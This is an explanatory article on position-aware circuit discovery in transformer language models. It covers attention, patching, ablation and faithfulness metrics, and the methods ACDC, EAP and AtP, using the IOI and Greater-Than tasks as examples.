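# Position-aware circuit discovery in transformer language models

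## Circuits and token positions

Position-aware circuit discovery methods identify which parts of a language model carry out a particular task, and at which tokens of the prompt. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform one task. Most automated methods for finding circuits include or exclude each component, such as an attention head, for the whole prompt. Position-aware methods do this separately at each token, so the same head can be in the circuit at one token and not at the next.

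That might matter because of how a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, processes text.

### How information moves in a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each, called the embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which the model's layers update in turn. A layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each of these computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the predicted next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based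 Language Models* that, because each component adds its result to the stream, the logits are a sum, apart from a normalisation step. The sum has one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP, so researchers can measure what any single component contributed.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the vector at that position, transforms it and writes the result to the same place. An attention head working at position $t$ has a wider view, because it also reads from the positions before $t$:

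$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector, which the head computes from the residual stream at position $i$, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream at $t$. The head computes the attention weights $a_{ti}$, which add up to one, by matching a query vector from position $t$ against a key vector from each position $i$. The condition $i \le t$ makes the model causal, so information passes between tokens only from earlier to later ones.

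Normalisation also acts on each position separately, which leaves attention as the only place where a transformer moves information between positions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, a paper about tracing data through software that calls language models, prove a version of this and check the proof by machine. They ask how a head's output at position $t$ responds to a small change in the residual stream $h_s$ at an earlier position $s$, and obtain

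$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_s} = a_{ts}\,\bigl(R_{\text{value}} + R_{\text{key}}\bigr)$$

where $R_{\text{value}} = W_O W_V$ is the influence that travels through the value, $W_V$ being the learned matrix for values, and $R_{\text{key}}$ is the influence that travels through the key:

$$R_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_O\,(v_s - \bar{o}_t)\,\bigl(W_K^\top q_t\bigr)^\top$$

Here $W_K$ is the learned matrix for keys, $q_t$ is the query, $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of the values, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. The attention weight $a_{ts}$ multiplies both. Xu and colleagues follow this through all the layers and show that a small change at $s$ has no effect at $t$ if no chain of attention leads from $s$ to $t$.

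In an ordinary transformer, that theorem excludes very little, since attention weights are almost never exactly zero and every position has some route to every later one. Researchers cannot ignore the routes with small weights either, because Xu and colleagues also prove that a small weight does not establish that nothing important passed along the route. To find out which routes matter for a task, researchers have to intervene on the model and measure the effect. Some recent hybrid models replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions, so a map of such a model that showed only attention would leave out real connections.

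### The computational graph, folded and unrolled

Because components pass information by adding to a shared vector, the model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output logits. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one is part of the input of the other. Every component takes as input the sum of everything before it, so each node has an edge to every node downstream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Researchers commonly treat the query, key and value inputs of a head as separate, which gives the graph 32,491 edges.

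An attention head runs at every token, but that graph shows all of its runs as a single node, however long the prompt is.

Unrolling the graph gives each component a separate node at each position, so a prompt of fourteen tokens has fourteen nodes for every head. Within-position edges connect two components at the same token through the residual stream. They are the edges of the folded graph, copied once per position. Only attention creates cross-position edges, which run from one position to a later one, where a head reads from the earlier token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses this unrolled graph. For the first of the two tasks below, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average, about eighteen times as many as in the folded graph. The much larger Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. The graph's size also changes with the length of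 the prompt, so the graphs for two prompts of different lengths do not match node for node.

A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task when researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it. A pooled circuit includes each chosen node or edge at every token position, while a positional circuit can include it at some positions and not others.

### Two tasks

Circuit discovery needs a task narrow enough for a program to score, and two such tasks recur throughout this literature.

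In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The metric is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

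Circuit experiments pair each original prompt, called the clean prompt, with a counterfactual prompt, a changed version that no longer has the same correct answer. For IOI, the usual counterfactual has three unrelated names, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name is still the likely next word, but because no name repeats, nothing in the sentence determines which name it should be.

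The Greater-Than task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, and has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Any two-digit continuation above 41 makes sense. With $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year $y$, and $YY$ for the start year, the metric is

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

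The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small scored 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. The counterfactual prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01: "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally raises the probability of years after 41 will now raise that of years after 01, many of which are wrong answers to the original prompt. GPT-2 stores common years, such as 1700, as one token and splits rarer ones in two, so Hanna and colleagues kept only years that split into a pair like "17" and "41". All the prompts therefore have the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position, which is true of few datasets.

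Greater-Than also illustrates the rule about attention. The last four MLPs of GPT-2 small, acting at the final token, do the most to make later years more likely. They depend on the start year, 41, which is four tokens earlier, but an MLP cannot read from earlier positions. Attention heads have to carry the start year forward, and Hanna and colleagues found heads that attend to that token from the final position.

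### Patching, and a head that matters at one word

The basic experiment in this field is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores its internal activations. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored counterfactual value, lets the model compute everything downstream as usual, and reads off the metric. The resulting change is the indirect effect of the patched node or edge. For an edge $e$, a clean prompt $x$, a counterfactual prompt $x'$ and a metric $M$,

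$$\mathrm{IE}(e) = M(x \mid e = e_{x'}) - M(x)$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on some prompt and falls to 2.5 after the patch. The indirect effect is −1, so the edge was raising the logit difference in favor of the right name. A positive effect means the edge was lowering it.

Patching a node changes the input of every component that reads from it, whereas patching an edge gives the counterfactual value only to the component at the receiving end. Patching every edge is slow, so researchers are interested in approximations. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) point out in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of teaching notes, that each edge needs its own forward pass through the model and that an unrolled graph has hundreds of thousands of edges.

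A researcher can patch a head at a single token on the unrolled graph. This is useful in IOI, where the model must detect that "John" appears twice in order to predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues found heads that do this at the second "John" and named them Duplicate Token Heads. There, such a head attends mostly to the first "John" and writes a signal into the residual stream that indicates that the name is a repeat and where the earlier copy is. Heads at the end of the sentence use this signal, and the model copies the other name.

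The same head, with the same weights, also runs at every other token. At the first "John" and at "Mary" it detects no repeat, because neither name appears earlier in the sentence and causal attention prevents the head from attending to later tokens. It probably does detect a repeat at the final "to", since that word appears earlier in the sentence. But a repeated preposition doesn't help the model choose between two people, and the counterfactual prompt repeats it too, so patching the head at that position should change little even if the head is active there.

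A pooled circuit that includes this head includes it at every token position from "When" to the final "to". A circuit can be a much smaller share of the model when each head is counted separately at each position. The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position.

The paper that introduced position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), an automated method for scoring edges at and between positions, makes the same case with the example of a transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. Any carry from the ones digits goes to the tens column, never directly to the hundreds. The circuit therefore has an edge from the ones position to the tens position but none from the ones to the hundreds. An account with one uniform mechanism at all positions would miss this difference.

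The example conveys the idea well, but it is idealised. Numerals put the largest digit first, so the ones digit comes after the tens digit in a prompt. A causal transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it could not pass a carry from the ones position back to the tens position. A model that writes its answer from left to right must compute any carry that affects the leading digit before it writes that digit, at positions after both numbers. The digits may also not have separate tokens. Haklay and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a three-digit number would probably occupy a single position.

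### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating every node and edge outside it. They commonly replace the removed activations in one of three ways.

- Zero ablation sets them to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested a reason: zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average of an activation as a kind of constant offset.
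- Mean ablation substitutes the average activation over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing on, and preserves whatever is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.
- Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, substitutes the activation from the counterfactual prompt.

The mean activation at a token position has no clear meaning when prompts differ in structure. For example, the fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and a conjunction in another. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only over prompts from the same template.

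Which circuit is correct also depends on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose correct circuit could therefore be compared with the results. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the model gives an attention head only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge must be in the circuit, but counterfactual ablation preserves it because token positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Three automated methods had earlier failed to recover the "true" circuit for this model. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit using the same type of ablation as the methods and adapted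 two of the methods to work on edges. For IOI, the equivalent choice is whether the circuit should include the machinery that decides to output a name, which is included under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Haklay and colleagues use a soft and a hard version. With $C$ for the circuit and $G$ for the full model, soft faithfulness is the ratio of their metric values:

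$$F_S(C) = \frac{M(C)}{M(G)}$$

Hard faithfulness compares only the predicted tokens, $C_T$ and $G_T$, at the final position $T$:

$$F_H(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_T = G_T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hard score over a dataset is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model agree. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives a soft faithfulness of 0.87.

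The soft and hard scores can disagree. A circuit that keeps only a small part of the logit difference may still rank "Mary" first, which gives it a poor soft score and a perfect hard one. A circuit may also keep the whole difference between "Mary" and "John" while ranking a third word above both, since the logit difference ignores every other token. Haklay and colleagues regard the hard score as closer to actual behaviour, though the soft score is more common. Neither score is informative without the circuit's size, because the full model, taken as a circuit, would score perfectly on both.

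Soft faithfulness can also exceed 1 or drop below 0, and it is sensitive to how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit under several procedures. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating with counterfactual values gave lower scores than ablating with means, and ignoring token positions consistently lowered the score. The test that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, gave a median well over 100%. Averaging the ratios from each prompt gave much higher figures than dividing one average by the other, and on a few prompts the ratio reached tens of thousands of percent.

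Miller and colleagues think that a test of a circuit should match how the circuit is specified, so researchers who specify it as edges should ablate edges, and those who specify it at particular token positions should ablate at those positions. They do not think that a single correct procedure exists.

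## Positions in hand-found circuits, and how automated methods pooled them (2022–2023)

Researchers found the first detailed circuits in GPT-2 small by hand, recording the token at which each attention head acts and the token it reads from. The automated methods of 2023 could search a whole model much faster, but they gave each connection a single score for the entire prompt.

### Five positions in the IOI circuit

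Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit using five token roles. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", IO is the indirect object, "Mary". S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is the token after it ("went"), S2 is the second "John", and END is the final "to". All 15 templates contain these roles, though their positions vary, so saying that a head acts at S2 describes its behavior across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects, so each role is one token.

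| Type of head | Acts at | Reads mainly from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | S1+1 | S1 | Copy information about the subject's name to the next token |
| Duplicate Token Heads | S2 | S1 | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where the earlier copy is |
| Induction Heads | S2 | S1+1 | Provide the same signal by a different route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | END | S2 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the subject |
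| Name Mover Heads | END | IO | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | END | IO | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | END | Varies | Take over if researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits. At each step they looked for heads that directly feed a part of the circuit they already knew. Ordinary activation patching cannot isolate such a link, because a patched head also affects the output through all the heads in later layers. They therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one sending head on chosen receivers:

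1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name counterfactual, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. The MLPs run as usual.
3. Store what the receivers would have received in that run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, overwrite only the receivers' inputs with the stored values, and read off the logit difference.

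The receivers can be the queries, keys or values of particular heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues began with every head at END as a possible sender and the logits as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the correct name. These Name Mover Heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

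Wang and colleagues next path-patched into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which the model computes at END, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 with a large effect. When they patched all four, the Name Mover Heads attended more to S1 and less to IO, so they called the four S-Inhibition Heads. These heads attend mainly from END to S2, so the researchers then path-patched into their values at S2. They found four more heads, which they divided into two pairs by attention pattern. From S2, the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and the Induction Heads attend to the token after it.

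An induction head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. This requires an earlier head to have marked that following token with information about the token before it. Wang and colleagues looked for such heads by patching into the Induction Heads' keys at S1+1, and found two that attend to the previous token.

The circuit also passes on information about position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with their output on altered prompts, some of which changed the name the signal referred to and some the place. When only the place was wrong, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong person. When only the name was wrong, it fell less, to 1.77. They also took the output from prompts with longer openings, which moved both "Johns" later but kept them the same distance apart. The logit difference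 barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The model therefore seems to rely on the distance between the two "Johns", not their absolute position in the prompt, which is a reason to describe the circuit by roles instead of token numbers.

### Greater-Than and causal tracing

The Greater-Than prompts come from a single template, so a token's position determines its role. Hanna and colleagues also used path patching. They patched components into the logits only at the final token, because components at other positions cannot directly affect the prediction there. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had notable effects. They then patched into the MLPs and found that MLP 9 relies on that head, while MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

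These heads attend from the final token to the start year. Hanna and colleagues projected the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary and found that they give the start year a higher logit than any other token. With a start year of 1741, the heads seem to pass "41" to the final position, where MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years greater than 41.

To test the circuit, they gave the original prompt only to the paths in the circuit and the counterfactual prompt to the rest of the model. The score was 0.727, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the score dropped to −0.366. The prompts, as well as the attention patterns, provide evidence about positions. They differ only in one token, the last two digits of the start year, so any effect of patching at the final token must have begun at the start-year token, though it could have passed through tokens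 in between.

Another early method, a form of activation patching called causal tracing, handled prompts that shared no template. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to factual statements missing their last word, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. They considered a state important if restoring it recovered much of the probability of the right answer.

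The subject may be one token long in one prompt and five in another, so Meng and colleagues averaged their causal tracing results by role, such as the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. MLPs in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. Causal tracing scores states, not the edges between them, so it doesn't produce a circuit. But averaging by role made it possible to combine results by position when prompts differ in length, and schemas later applied a similar idea to circuits.

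### Attention patterns as evidence

According to Haklay and colleagues, who later automated the search for positional circuits, researchers connected heads across positions in these hand-found circuits when a head at one position attended strongly to another position. They argue that this method doesn't scale, is prone to human bias, and relies on attention weights that may be strong even when the connection has no causal effect on the metric.

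The objection about scale is hard to dispute. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, yet the IOI analysis took several rounds of patching and inspection, each with its own choice of receivers. Wang and colleagues list the model's small size as a limitation.

The choice of where to look can bias a circuit search. The S-Inhibition Heads gave S2 an average attention weight of 0.51, so about half of their attention went to other tokens, but the search for heads that feed their values concentrated on S2. A search that follows the largest weights can also miss something important that passes through a small one, which Xu and colleagues proved is possible.

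The causal objection is weaker, at least against the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues used attention patterns to choose which position to examine, then intervened there and measured the change in the logit difference. They did this at S2 for the values of the S-Inhibition Heads and at S1+1 for the keys of the Induction Heads. They relied more on attention patterns to decide what each head does. They identified the Duplicate Token Heads mostly by what those heads attend to, and they list further checks, such as analyzing the heads' weights, that they did not have time to run.

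### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow of earlier circuit research. Researchers choose a task, with a dataset and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model. They then patch repeatedly to remove everything that isn't needed for the task. Conmy and colleagues' method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates only the patching. Researchers still choose beforehand whether to split components by token position, just as they choose between whole heads and single neurons.

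ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one by one by giving the edge its counterfactual value and running the model. It then compares the prediction with the full model's using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what is left of the graph so far, and $\tau$ for a threshold that the researcher sets, ACDC permanently removes an edge $e$ if

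$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Edges that ACDC has already removed keep their counterfactual values, so it runs each test in a partly pruned model. The order of the tests can therefore affect the result, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which it did.

On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. On IOI, one 8-minute run on a single A100 GPU kept nine heads, all from the hand-found circuit. That run treated each head's query, key and value as one input, and it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct answer less likely. A lower threshold recovered them but also added many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

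Conmy and colleagues ran these experiments on the folded graph, in which each test patches an edge at every token at once. The consequences are clearest in their experiment on docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had studied a small model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, that completes a docstring with the name of the function's next argument. They treated a head's output at each token as a separate node and found that head 4 in layer 1 had two roles at different positions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could infer this from ACDC's output, because their graph had only one node for the head.

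"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" explains that it did not split the graph by position because the docstring prompts are long and the experiments would have been much slower. It does not regard this as a fundamental limitation, and in a separate experiment on how GPT-2 small predicts gendered pronouns, it used ACDC to isolate the effects of individual positions. The algorithm can therefore search a positional graph, so pooling positions was a choice about which graph to give it.

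### EAP, and the step that adds up positions

ACDC visits each edge once and needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. A graph cannot have more edges than the square of its number of nodes, so the number of passes grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. ACDC is still slow on a large model.

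Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these tests with an estimate. Let $u$ be the component that sends information along an edge $e$, and $v$ the component that receives it. The output of $u$ is $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z_u^*$ on the counterfactual prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ gives the rate at which the metric changes for small changes in each number of $v$'s input. EAP estimates the indirect effect of the edge as

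$$\mathrm{IE}(e) \;\approx\; (z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M(x)$$

If a sender outputs a single number that rises by 2 in the counterfactual run, and the metric falls by 0.5 for each unit of increase, EAP estimates the effect as 2 × (−0.5) = −1. For a vector, EAP does this multiplication for every entry and adds the results. This first-order Taylor approximation assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean and counterfactual values.

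The method is fast because a component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. A small change in that input has the same effect whichever component caused it, so every edge into $v$ shares one gradient. One forward pass on each prompt gives every component's output, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the gradient at every component's input. EAP then keeps the $k$ edges whose scores have the largest absolute values.

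The formula above does not show the token positions. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, the sender has an output vector at each token and the receiver has a gradient at each token, and the dot product runs over all of them. Written out, the score is

$$g(e) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(z_{u,t}^* - z_{u,t}\bigr)^\top\, \nabla_{v,t} M(x)$$

Syed and colleagues do not spell out this sum in their paper, but they compute it in *Edge Attribution Patching*, the code repository they released with it. The code multiplies the receiver's gradient by the difference between the sender's clean and counterfactual outputs, which gives one product for every prompt, token and entry of the vector. It adds all these products into one number with a single command, then takes the absolute value of the sum. The code subtracts the counterfactual output from the clean one, the reverse of the order in the paper, but the absolute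 value removes the difference in sign.

The programmers had considered keeping positions separate. Next to this step, the code has a commented-out loop over positions with the note "TODO add this back in!" The code also identifies each head with an index that has slots for the prompt, the token position and the head. It leaves the first two slots empty, so the index covers every prompt and position.

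Suppose an edge in an IOI prompt contributes −0.6 at S2, −0.1 at END and nothing elsewhere. EAP sums these to −0.7 and ranks the edge by the absolute value, 0.7. If that score is high enough, the edge enters the circuit at every token. Another edge that contributes −0.05 at each of fourteen tokens gets the same score.

The sum is the right estimate of a pooled patch's effect, because ACDC overwrites an edge at all positions together, and the first-order estimate of that combined change is the sum of the estimates for the separate positions. It is a less suitable measure of how much the model uses an edge, since contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

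The term for each position also includes effects that reach the output through attention. If a Duplicate Token Head's output changes at S2, the S-Inhibition Heads receive different information from that position, and the prediction at END changes. The backward pass follows this route, so the gradient at S2 includes the effect. But the link from S2 to END has no separate score because, as Haklay and colleagues point out, EAP's formula applies only when the sender and receiver are at the same token. Leaving out the sum would therefore have given within-position edges separate scores, while cross-position edges needed a new formula.

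Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC by how well each recovered the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. EAP did best on two of the three, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. EAP cannot use the KL divergence because the clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

EAP's scores are only rough estimates of the true effects. On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge, estimated and measured effects were weakly correlated ($R^2 = 0.27$), and Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP estimated effects at about twice their true size. The worst errors they examined involved edges from the embeddings, where the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, and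 they recommend running EAP first, because it is faster, and then ACDC.

### Why pooling was attractive

Pooling makes the graph much smaller. For IOI, the unrolled graph has about eighteen times as many edges as the pooled one. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so the number of forward passes would grow by about the same factor. A run of several hours, like some of Conmy and colleagues' larger experiments, would take days.

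This argument is weaker for EAP, which already computes a product at each token and then sums the products. Keeping the within-position scores separate would have taken more memory but no extra passes through the model.

Pooling also removes the need to align prompts. To average the score of an edge at S2 over a dataset, researchers must know which token is S2 in each prompt. Wang and colleagues knew this because they had written the templates, but natural text has no such labels. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on induction, using 40 passages of 300 tokens each from a collection of web text. Each passage contained a repeated pair of tokens, and they measured how well the circuit predicted the second token of the pair when the pair recurred. The repeats fell in different places in different passages, so token 150 in one passage did not correspond to token 150 in another. A pooled score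 could still be averaged over all 40 passages without labels.

The clean and counterfactual versions of a single prompt still have to line up token for token, because EAP subtracts one set of activations from the other at each position.

The prompts for the main tasks were already aligned, though. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template for IOI and 100 prompts from one template for Greater-Than. Each token position had the same role in every prompt, so they could have split the graph by position without labelling anything.

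The way these methods were evaluated gave researchers little reason to distinguish positions. They counted how many edges of a hand-found circuit a method recovered and how many others it wrongly included. For this comparison, Conmy and colleagues first translated the hand-found circuits into the folded graph by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next group that it feeds. This produced 1,041 edges for the IOI circuit and 262 for the Greater-Than circuit, but it discarded the positions that Wang and colleagues had recorded. A method got full credit for an edge from a Duplicate Token Head to an S-Inhibition Head whether or not it identified that the model uses that edge at S2, so a positional circuit could not have scored higher than a pooled one on this test.

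## First automated scores for separate positions (2024)

In 2024, several research groups published automated methods that score parts of a language model separately at each token. Depending on the method, these parts were connections between layers, query and key vectors, attention heads, or features learned by a second network. The methods recovered some of the positional detail that the automated methods of 2023 had discarded. But none scored the connections through which an individual attention head reads from an earlier token, and none offered a general way to combine scores from prompts with different structures.

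### EAP without the sum over tokens

The smallest change was to leave out EAP's sum over tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, using mamba-370m, a 370-million-parameter model without attention heads. They wanted to see whether circuit methods designed for transformers would work on another architecture.

In each of the model's 48 layers, two components carry information between tokens. A convolution combines each token's vector with those of the two tokens before it. A state-space model updates a hidden state one token at a time, so it can carry information over long distances. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, as in a transformer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could therefore draw the same kind of graph, with 1,225 edges connecting the embeddings and each layer to every later layer and the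 output.

Syed and colleagues had summed EAP's products over both tokens and vector entries. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso summed them over vector entries only and averaged the results over prompts, so each edge has one score per token position. For 20-token prompts, this gives 24,500 scores instead of 1,225.

Their version of the IOI task uses three names. In one prompt, the friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should answer "Lucas". The counterfactual prompt changes a name so that a different answer is correct. After scoring the edges, they kept just enough of the top-scoring ones to reach 85% accuracy.

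In the resulting circuit, nearly every earlier layer has an edge to layer 39 at each of the five places where a name occurs. The embeddings also send the names directly to most layers up to 40, but to none after that. At the final token, layer 39 has edges to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and to the output. This suggests that layer 39 collects the names and writes the answer to the final token.

The circuit also has edges from layer 39 at other tokens, including seven at "gave". Their scores were very low, and when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed every edge from layer 39 except those at the final token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. They also separately patched the layer's output at one token at a time, and only patching the final token mattered. They conclude that layer 39 writes the information needed for the task only at that token. The other edges may be mostly spurious, or removing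 them may activate some backup mechanism.

At least one edge in the circuit seems to have no effect. Layer 28 has an edge to layer 39 at the first name but no incoming edge there. Nothing before the first name differs between the clean and counterfactual prompts, so this edge carries the counterfactual value whether or not it is in the circuit. EAP scores each edge separately and does not check whether the edges it keeps form a complete path.

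The circuit also cannot show information moving between tokens, because this happens inside a layer and each edge joins two layers at the same token. For example, layer 34 has an incoming edge but no outgoing one at the fourth name, and an outgoing edge to layer 39 at the next token, "and". The layer may be moving information one token forward.

### Which layers move information

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso investigated these moves with a separate experiment on token cross-talk, their term for any effect of one token on the model's processing of a later one. In every layer, they replaced the input to the convolution with its counterfactual value at all tokens. The state-space model takes its input from the convolution, so this cut both components off from the clean prompt, but the layers could still process each token in place.

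They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for each combination of template and counterfactual type. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, even though the model performs badly without it. Layer 0 therefore seems to work mostly on each token separately.

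The experiment blocks only the information that differs between the two prompts, so any information the model moves between tokens in both prompts still gets through. The experiment also identifies layers rather than pairs of tokens. For layer 39, further patching showed that the convolution shifts each name one token forward and the hidden state then carries the information to the end of the prompt.

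### Queries and keys

In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and gradient-based scores are least reliable for the query and key vectors, which determine where a head attends. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this problem in *AtP* (2024) using attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a node in the same way that EAP does for an edge. In their attention experiments, each head has a separate query, key, value and output node at every token. In other experiments, each MLP neuron is a node at every token. Measuring every effect directly would be very slow, since DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

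Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many queries and keys had large true effects but low estimated ones. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because researchers can check the highest-scoring nodes by patching them, but they will not check a node with a low score.

The softmax often causes the error. It converts a head's scores for the tokens it can attend to into positive weights that add up to one. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in the query barely alters the weights, so the gradient and the estimate are both close to zero. But patching replaces the whole query, and the counterfactual query may shift the head's attention to a different token.

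Suppose patching one key lowers its token's score, relative to the other tokens, from 6 to −6. The attention weight on that token falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of almost 1. But at a score of 6, the weight changes by only about 0.0025 per unit of score, so a linear estimate over the 12-unit drop predicts a change of 0.03.

The solution is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Let $a_t$ be the weights that a head at position $t$ gives to the tokens it can read, and $a_t^*$ the weights that result from combining the counterfactual query with the clean keys. The corrected estimate for the query $q_t$ is

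$$\hat{I}(q_t) = (a_t^* - a_t)^\top\, \nabla_{a_t} M(x)$$

A key affects the head at every later position that can read from it. With $a_t^{(s)}$ for the weights after replacing only the key at position $s$, the estimate for that key is

$$\hat{I}(k_s) = \sum_{t \ge s} \bigl(a_t^{(s)} - a_t\bigr)^\top\, \nabla_{a_t} M(x)$$

A simple implementation of the formula for keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in time proportional to the square, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

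Each term in the formula for keys concerns one pair of positions. In an IOI prompt, for example, one term estimates how the key at S2 affects the head at END. Kramár and colleagues add the terms to get one score for each key, which loses the information about where the head reads it. PEAP later scored these pairs separately.

They found a second kind of error. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. A small error in one can then make the total look close to zero. To reduce this error, they recompute the scores once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then average the absolute values. This takes an extra backward pass per layer. They call this technique GradDrop, and they call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

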